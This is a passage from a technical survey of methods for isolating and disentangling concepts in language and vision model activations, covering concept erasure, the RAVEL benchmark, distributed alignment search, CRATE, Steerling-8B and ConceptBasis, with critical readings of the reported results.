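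The second limit mattered in practice. Gender was still readable with 58.6% accuracy on new biographies, and 68.5% when Naowarat and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify professions. The effect was larger in HuBERT, a speech model. They estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 people and tested the erasure on 40 others. A probe could still identify the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they estimated the subspace from the same recordings used to train the probe, the probe did no better than guessing.

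More data helped, but only up to a point. With 1,172 speakers and a 40-dimensional subspace, the remaining accuracy was 39.7%. Enlarging the subspace to 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions improved containment, reducing that accuracy to 6.9%, but it weakened isolation because a probe could then identify speech sounds from the subspace about 70% of the time.

How well a concept can be changed alone also depends on which concept is erased. Erasing gender from BERT with LEACE raised the error rate for profession only slightly, from 25.3% to 26.5%, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Profession has 28 classes and gender has two, so profession takes up many more dimensions and its subspace is more likely to overlap with others. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since the professions in the data don't have equal shares of men and women.

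### Swapping one attribute and keeping the rest

Steering changes a feature by an arbitrary amount, which may produce an activation that no text would. An interchange intervention avoids much of this problem by taking the new value from the model's activation on another text. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this idea. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

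To test whether a proposed part of the activation represents a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on a text about Paris and another about Tokyo, then replaces that part of the Paris activation with the same part of the Tokyo activation. The benchmark requires the model's answer about the continent of Paris to change to Asia, and its answers about other attributes, such as the country, to stay the same.

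| Prompt about Paris | Answer wanted after the swap | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Asia | The target attribute changes |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | Other attributes stay the same |

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the borrowed value. The Iso score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute's answer correct, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

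Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and co-workers introduced in 2023, learns a subspace from such swaps. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swapped activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + U U^\top \left(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}\right)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $U$, so that the model gives Tokyo's answer to questions about the target attribute. The original method ignores all other attributes. Huang and colleagues added a second objective, which trains $U$ so that the model still gives Paris's answers to questions about those attributes. They call this the multi-task version.

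They tested these and other methods on Llama 2 7B, using either entities (such as cities) or prompts that were new to the method.

| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Labels to select components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels to select features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
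| Adversarial linear probe | Labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | Swaps, target attribute only | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task version | Swaps, all attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

With no swap, no target attribute would change and every other attribute would stay correct, giving a Cause score near 0, an Iso score near 100% and a final score of about 50%. The unsupervised methods scored below this baseline, and even the best method was far from separating attributes completely. Sparse autoencoders were at a further disadvantage because they lose part of the activation when they reconstruct it.

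All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. If a model works out a city's language partly from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language. Part of the low score may therefore come from how the model reasons about cities, and no choice of subspace could remove that part. Separation also improved in deeper layers. The multi-task method could change the model's answer about a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16.

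The method is also limited because the swap uses the same directions to read from one activation and to write into the other. In the example with $(t, t, s)$, no such swap can transfer the verb form while always keeping the tone, because the correction to the third number must depend on the tense, not on the other text's sentiment.

These results are from 2024 and cover only one model, which is now old. Two larger benchmarks, AxBench and MIB, followed in 2025. According to Mueller and colleagues, such studies suggest that sparse autoencoders are generally worse than simple supervised methods such as probes and differences of averages. However, AxBench and MIB test steering one concept at a time, so they don't show how often steering one concept disturbs others. Unsupervised methods such as Shafran and colleagues' mixtures of factor analysers, tested in Gemma, have since narrowed the gap on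 city attributes.

### The few changes that alter a behaviour

Distributed alignment search requires someone to name the attributes in advance. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) instead start from a model's behaviour and look for the concepts that must change for the behaviour to change.

In the example, a model predicts from short biographies whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for lawyers and doctors and "no" for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it answers "yes" more often for men than for women. This gives four groups of biographies with different probabilities of "yes".

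| Groups compared | Concept that has to change |
|---|---|
| High-earning and low-earning occupations | Occupation |
| Men and women in middle-earning occupations | Gender |

A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two groups if it has to change to get from the first group's behaviour to the second's, and if changing it alone is enough for at least some inputs. The main assumption is that every concept behind the behaviour is a causal differentiating concept for some pair of groups.

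The method compresses the model's last-layer activation into a few numbers, one for each concept it expects to find. Training has two aims. A simple classifier must be able to predict the group from these numbers. For each pair of groups, there must also be two examples, one from each group, whose numbers differ in a single position. In symbols, if $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z_l$ are the numbers for the two examples, training makes

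$$\lVert \hat z_l - \hat z_k - \hat\delta_{kl} \rVert^2$$

small for the closest pair it can find, where the learned shift $\hat\delta_{kl}$ has only one non-zero entry.

The second aim determines which axes the method learns. Prediction alone would allow any linear mixture of occupation and gender, but with mixed axes, changing only gender would alter both numbers. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the concepts, though not their order or scale. Sparsity again selects the axes, but here it applies to the differences between behaviours rather than to the number of concepts in a text, so a concept present in every text, such as tense, could meet this condition.

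They tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers, so that they knew the two concepts behind the behaviour. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and reconstruction of the input | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Prediction and single-concept shifts | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two features that best predict the behaviour | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

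The comparison between the first two rows is the most convincing, because both networks learned to predict the behaviour but only the second had the constraint on shifts. The constraint wasn't the only difference, though, since the first network also had to reconstruct its input. The sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they weren't trained to predict this behaviour, and the limit of two features penalises them for splitting concepts. When Goyal and colleagues used labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' disentanglement rose to 0.76, but their informativeness was only 0.62.

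Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to real refusals by the same model. They sorted prompts into three groups by how likely the model was to refuse them, and the method arranged harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only sound harmful along two axes. They interpret the axes as harmfulness and topic. This interpretation is plausible but unconfirmed, because there are no known concepts to compare the axes with.

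Despite the word "causal" in the name, these experiments only test how well concepts can be read from activations. The changes that define a differentiating concept are made in an assumed, simplified model of the behaviour, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering the language model itself for later work. A disentanglement score of 0.86 therefore doesn't guarantee that moving an activation along the gender axis would change the model's answer and nothing else. The autoencoders in Mueller and colleagues' study also had high disentanglement scores, but steering with them had side effects.

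## Training a model to keep its concepts apart

The methods described so far search a trained model's activations for separate concepts. Ordinary training does not directly reward keeping concepts apart, so some researchers add terms to the objective or redesign the layers to give each concept its own axis, subspace or vector.

### Whitened axes and polarised subspaces

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, replaces one of the network's normalisation layers. The new layer subtracts the average activation and whitens the result. Whitened activations vary equally in every direction, so the layer can turn its axes freely. Training chooses perpendicular axes $q_j$ to maximise

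$$\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i \in \text{examples of } j} \langle q_j, \tilde f_i \rangle$$

where $\tilde f_i$ is the whitened activation for image $i$ and $n_j$ is the number of example images for concept $j$. Each chosen concept therefore gets the axis on which its examples have a high average value. Chen and colleagues reported that this didn't hurt the classifier's accuracy. But axes can be uncorrelated and still mix concepts. As *ConceptBasis* points out, an axis fitted to photographs of airplanes also captures sky, because the photographs contain both.

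For text, Balasubramanian, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Polarized-VAE*, used distance to separate meaning from syntax. Their variational autoencoder gives each sentence one vector for its meaning and another for its syntax, and rebuilds the sentence from both. In each of the two subspaces, training compares a sentence $z$ with a similar sentence $z_p$ and $m$ dissimilar ones $z_{n_1}, \dots, z_{n_m}$, and adds the penalty

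$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 + d(z, z_p) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} d(z, z_{n_j})\Big), \qquad d = \tfrac12 (1 - \cos)$$

The distance $d$ is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for opposite vectors. The penalty can be zero only if every two dissimilar sentences have opposite vectors, which is impossible for three sentences that all differ from one another. In practice, the penalty pulls the vectors of similar sentences together and spreads the rest out.

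The researchers tested the separation by combining the meaning vector of one sentence with the syntax vector of another and decoding the result. Five people compared the output with the outputs of an ordinary variational autoencoder and a 2019 system that used adversarial training. The table shows how often each system came first on 100 examples.

| Criterion | Ordinary autoencoder | 2019 system | Polarized-VAE |
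|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first sentence's meaning | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Takes on the second sentence's syntax | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| Fluency | 43% | 19% | 38% |

The new system's output shared very few words with the sentence that supplied the syntax, so the syntax vector seems to have held little of that sentence's meaning. The system was less successful at passing on the syntax itself.

### Coding rate reduction

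In 2020, Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and co-workers proposed a single objective that separates whole groups of activations. It uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per activation it takes to record a set of activations to within an error $\epsilon$. For $n$ activations of $d$ numbers each, arranged as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the rate is

$$R(Z) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2} Z Z^\top\right)$$

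The determinant is a product with one factor for each main direction in the data, and a factor is larger the further the activations spread along its direction. Activations that fill many directions therefore have a high rate, and activations near a single line have a low one. The coding rate reduction compares the whole set with its groups $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, where group $j$ contains $n_j$ activations:

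$$\Delta R = R(Z) - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n} R(Z_j)$$

Training maximises $\Delta R$ while keeping the activations at a fixed length, since otherwise it could raise the rate just by making them longer. An example is two groups of equal size in a plane, with activations of length 1 and $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$.

| Arrangement | Rate of the whole | Average rate of the groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups on the same line | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
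| Two lines, 60 degrees apart | 3.29 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Two lines at right angles | 3.46 | 2.20 | 1.26 |
| Both groups spread evenly in all directions | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |

Separating the groups takes both expansion and compression, because the last arrangement expands the whole set without separating anything, and compression alone allows both groups to share a line. For two lines whose directions have a cosine of $c$, the determinant in the first term is $121 - 100c^2$, which is largest when $c = 0$. Likewise, for groups with more dimensions whose shapes stay fixed, the rate of the whole set is highest when the groups occupy orthogonal subspaces, because overlapping groups leave some directions less well used. The objective also rewards a group for spreading out within its own subspace, so the groups don't shrink to single points.

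This objective favours orthogonality, so it discourages superposition. It also puts each activation in one group, which suits mutually exclusive categories such as dogs and cars. But a sentence can be both negative and in the past tense. Treating the four combinations of tense and sentiment as four groups would spread the past tense over two subspaces and mix it with sentiment in both.

### CRATE

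Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, used this idea to derive an architecture that they call CRATE. They replaced the labelled groups with $K$ low-dimensional subspaces that the network learns, and added sparsity. The objective is to maximise

$$R(Z) - R^c(Z;\, U_1, \dots, U_K) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0$$

where $R^c$ is the rate for recording the tokens' projections onto the subspaces $U_k$, and $\lVert Z \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero numbers. Each layer carries out one approximate round of optimisation, in two steps.

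1. **Compression.** In each subspace, the layer compares every token's coordinates with those of the other tokens and moves the token towards a weighted average of similar ones. This lowers $R^c$. It closely resembles attention, except that one matrix does the work of the usual three.
2. **Sparsification.** The layer rewrites each token as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary $D$, by repeating

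$$A \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\big(A - \eta D^\top(DA - Z) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each step. Starting from $A = 0$, the first round computes weighted sums, lowers them by a fixed amount and applies ReLU, much as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does. The next round subtracts what the active entries already explain, which reduces interference between them.

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built a version of CRATE for text with two such rounds per layer and four times as many dictionary entries as dimensions. They added a mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) includes a derivation for these left-to-right models. In CRATE, the next layer receives $DA$ itself, so researchers can change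 an entry of $A$ without the reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder adds.

However, the derivation determines only the form of the layers. Training on next-token prediction sets the values of $U_k$ and $D$, and those values need not improve the original objective. Early in training, the share of active entries fell from layer to layer, as Bai and Ma intended, but this trend faded with further training. CRATE's codes also had more active entries than GPT-2's neurons did, though the comparison is uneven because a CRATE code represents the whole activation, while GPT-2's neurons represent only what one layer adds to it.

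Bai and Ma used two other language models to measure interpretability. One described each neuron or dictionary entry from passages that activated it, and the other used the description to predict its activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, as a percentage. Each cell gives CRATE's score first and then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Strongest and random passages | Random passages only | Very short passages |
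|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

The paper's headline improvement of 103% is for six-layer models on random passages. At 12 layers, CRATE's advantage over GPT-2 almost disappears on the other two measures, and with one layer GPT-2 does better. All the scores are low in absolute terms. On very short passages, training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the small models helped far more than switching to CRATE. It raised GPT-2's score by 38 points and CRATE's by 35, although on longer passages it lowered CRATE's score by 10.

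CRATE was worse at predicting text. With three layers its loss was 3.46, compared with 3.11 for a GPT-2 model of almost the same size, so on average it gave the right token about 70% of the probability that GPT-2 did. The gap in loss grew from 0.23 with one layer to 0.35 with three. Bai and Ma suspect that the sparsification step is responsible.

### Steerling-8B

Training determines what each direction in CRATE means. In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and co-workers introduced in 2020, researchers choose the meanings in advance. The network first predicts a set of labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then uses only those to predict the answer, such as the species. No list of labels could cover everything that matters for generating text, so a later version added a second channel for unlabelled concepts.

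In August 2026, the company Guide Labs applied this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Just before its final step, it splits the activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

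Here $k_i$ is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that known concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is that concept's vector. The second part does the same for the unknown concepts, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. There are 33,732 known concepts and three times as many unknown ones, but in the finished model at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at once. The final step is linear, so the score of a possible token $y$, with vector $W_y$, is an exact sum:

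$$\langle h, W_y \rangle = \sum_i k_i \langle K_i, W_y \rangle + \sum_j u_j \langle U_j, W_y \rangle + \langle \varepsilon, W_y \rangle$$

Because the residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up to exactly $h$ even if the concept vectors were random. Training uses four loss terms to make the concepts meaningful and keep the residual small.

- **Prediction:** the usual penalty for wrong predictions, here of masked tokens.
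- **Concepts:** the labels show which concepts occur in a passage, but not where. The model's probability that concept $i$ occurs at least once is $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$, where $t$ runs over the passage's masked tokens. This term penalises differences between that probability and the label.
- **Reconstruction:** $\hat u$ should equal what remains of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts.
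- **Independence:** $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ should be uncorrelated. If the rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold their values at $M$ masked tokens, minus the averages, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert_F^2}{d^2 (M - 1)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Training also switches off the residual at random, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

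The independence term separates the known concepts, as a single block, from the unknown ones. None of the four terms pushes two known concepts, such as football and tennis, apart. About 135,000 vectors in a space with only thousands of dimensions have to overlap, whether training or a sparse autoencoder produces them. This undermines Madsen and colleagues' argument that the design avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector.

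The independence term also detects only linear relationships. In the earlier example with activations $(t, 2s, ts)$, the penalty would be zero if the known part held $t$ and the unknown part held $2s$ and $ts$, even though $2s$ and $ts$ together determine the tense.

### Where the known concepts come from

To produce the labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. They grouped 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged similar ones. The same language model named the clusters, and a smaller trained model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

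Almost all the concepts on the list, about 33,600, describe what a text is about. The rest cover tone (about 80), references to demographic groups (38) and matters relevant to AI alignment (8). Science accounts for 38% of the whole list because the training data contain so much of it. A grammatical property like tense would probably end up in the unknown channel.

Nine people reviewed 100 concepts, seeing only the words most strongly associated with each one. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and judged the list incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of related concepts. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled texts, but it doesn't show that the vector $K_i$ holds only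 the named concept.

Madsen and colleagues discuss this risk, known as concept leakage, and give the example of a sports concept that also carries information about gender. To guard against it, they started training by giving the final step the correct labels instead of the model's own estimates, then gradually did so less often. The concepts became less separate as the model relied more on its own estimates and the masking became heavier. The independence penalty rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

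### What the unknown channel carries

The paper measures how much the concepts matter with a ratio called concept contribution. It is the sum of the sizes of the known and unknown contributions to a token's score, divided by the total including the residual. Three invented cases show what this ratio leaves out.

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Token's score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
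| 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 90% |
| 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 90% |

In the second case, unnamed concepts contribute nearly all of the score. In the third, the contributions of named and unnamed concepts largely cancel out, and the residual supplies two thirds of the score. Steerling's concept contribution was 87.6% before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a typical prediction the named ones explain.

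The table shows all four of the paper's measures at three stages of training.

| Measure | Main training | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence penalty (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

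The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model learned the concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to a passage, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of roughly 0.002. The match between the concepts' names and the words they promote is better evidence of meaning, because no loss term trained it directly during the main run.

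After instruction tuning, the known and unknown parts overlapped more than at either earlier stage. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the user's words and the model's reply can involve quite different concepts.

### Separation in training and in use

If the model uses a concept's vector, adding that vector should bring the concept into the text. But after the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts that Madsen and colleagues tried never became active, however strongly they added the vector. The final step uses $K_i$, but steering also adds it in earlier layers, and training had not encouraged those layers to respond to it.

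They therefore included four short phases in the further training. In these phases, they added concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words typical of it. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on its quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
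| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering now matches prompting's overall score, although the prompting score comes from the earlier version of the model. Most of the gain in expressing the concept may have come from parts of the further training other than the steering phases. In a shorter comparison, adding those phases raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24.

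None of these scores measures what happens to other concepts. Mueller and colleagues found that features with additive effects can still each change several concepts, and the same could be true of Steerling's vectors.

### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer hurts performance more as models grow. They trained two families of smaller models, left-to-right and diffusion, with and without the layer, varying the amount of computing by a factor of about a thousand. In both families, loss fell slightly faster with more computing when the model had the layer. Adding the layer changed the exponent relating loss to computing from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

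This is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested. But the list of concepts was the same for every model size, which put the smallest models at a disadvantage. The concept layer made up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model and 4% of Steerling. This disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which probably explains part of the faster improvement, as the paper acknowledges.

The four interpretability measures also improved with more compute. Larger models separated the known and unknown parts better, while more training data mainly improved the match between concepts and words. The forecasts for Steerling were less consistent. Its independence penalty, where lower is better, was 1.55. A formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16, while one that treats model size and data separately predicted 0.62, even though it fitted the small models more closely. The penalty also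 varies with the scale of the activations, since halving $\hat u$ would cut it to a quarter without removing any dependence. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need some caution.

The comparison at full size is with other organisations' models, all of which used between 2 and 16 times as much computing.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
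| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling's average score is about 11% below the average of the other six models, which are all old by late 2026. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the gap doesn't isolate how much interpretability lowers performance. Some of Steerling's weakness came from choices unrelated to concepts. Its MMLU score fell during the main run when the masking became too heavy, then recovered by 17 points in further training. Comparing Steerling with a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without a concept layer would measure the effect of interpretability directly.

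In a smaller test, Madsen and colleagues made the bottleneck stricter by removing the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concept channels. This reduced the model's abilities so much that they decided to keep the residual.

### ConceptBasis

*ConceptBasis* (November 2026) separates individual concepts, which Steerling's objective doesn't do, but its list of concepts is much shorter. It uses SigLIP 2, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. The method leaves this model unchanged and trains two small adapter networks that convert its embeddings from 1,536 numbers to 256. The labels for each image cover 256 visual concepts and came from a language model that can also process images.

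Suppose redness adds (1, 0) to an embedding and roundness adds (0, 1). Half of the pictures show something red, and 80% of the red things are round, compared with 20% of the others. The difference between the average embeddings with and without redness is then (1, 0.6), because it includes some roundness. To avoid this, the method estimates all the concepts' effects together with ridge regression:

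$$B = \left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n} + \alpha I\right)^{-1} \frac{Y^\top Z}{n}$$

The rows of $Y$ hold the labels for the $n$ pictures, and the rows of $Z$ hold their embeddings, both with averages subtracted. $\alpha$ keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated. Each row of $B$ estimates what one concept adds to the embedding when the other listed concepts stay the same. In the example, the row for redness is close to (1, 0). Training penalises the squared cosines between the rows of $B$, while a second objective keeps each picture's embedding close to that of its caption.

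The main test is to add up the directions for ten attributes of a picture and use the sum to search for that picture among 278, all showing kinds of object absent from the adapters' training data. The last column shows how often the right picture was among the top five results.

| Training of the adapters | Directions used in the test | Typical overlap (cosine) | Right picture in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
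| Captions only | Differences of averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Captions only | Regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Captions only | Regression, then made exactly orthogonal | 0 | 65.7% |
| Also separates differences of averages | Differences of averages | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| Also separates regression directions (ConceptBasis) | Regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| Also practises the search task | Regression | 0.104 | 82.2% |

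Better estimates reduce the overlap but barely improve the search. Making the directions orthogonal afterwards helps more, and reshaping the embeddings helps the most. Ordinary searches between pictures and captions still worked about as well, at 96.7% compared with 96.8% before.

An overlap of 0.057 is unremarkable by itself, because random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.063. The search results show that the directions still carry their concepts. They also show that low overlap isn't the whole explanation, since adapters trained directly on the search task did best with almost twice as much overlap. This doesn't contradict the theorem that ties generalisation to orthogonal directions, because the theorem applies only to models that succeed on every combination of concepts, and no method here comes close.

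Separation made single concepts harder to detect. Across 174 concepts, the regression's directions scored an average of 0.868 at ranking pictures that show a concept above pictures that don't, compared with 0.907 for differences of averages (0.5 is chance). Differences of averages score higher because they also contain related concepts that help with detection, as sky helps to identify an airplane. The regression controls only for the 256 concepts on its list, so an unlisted concept can still be mixed into any of its directions.
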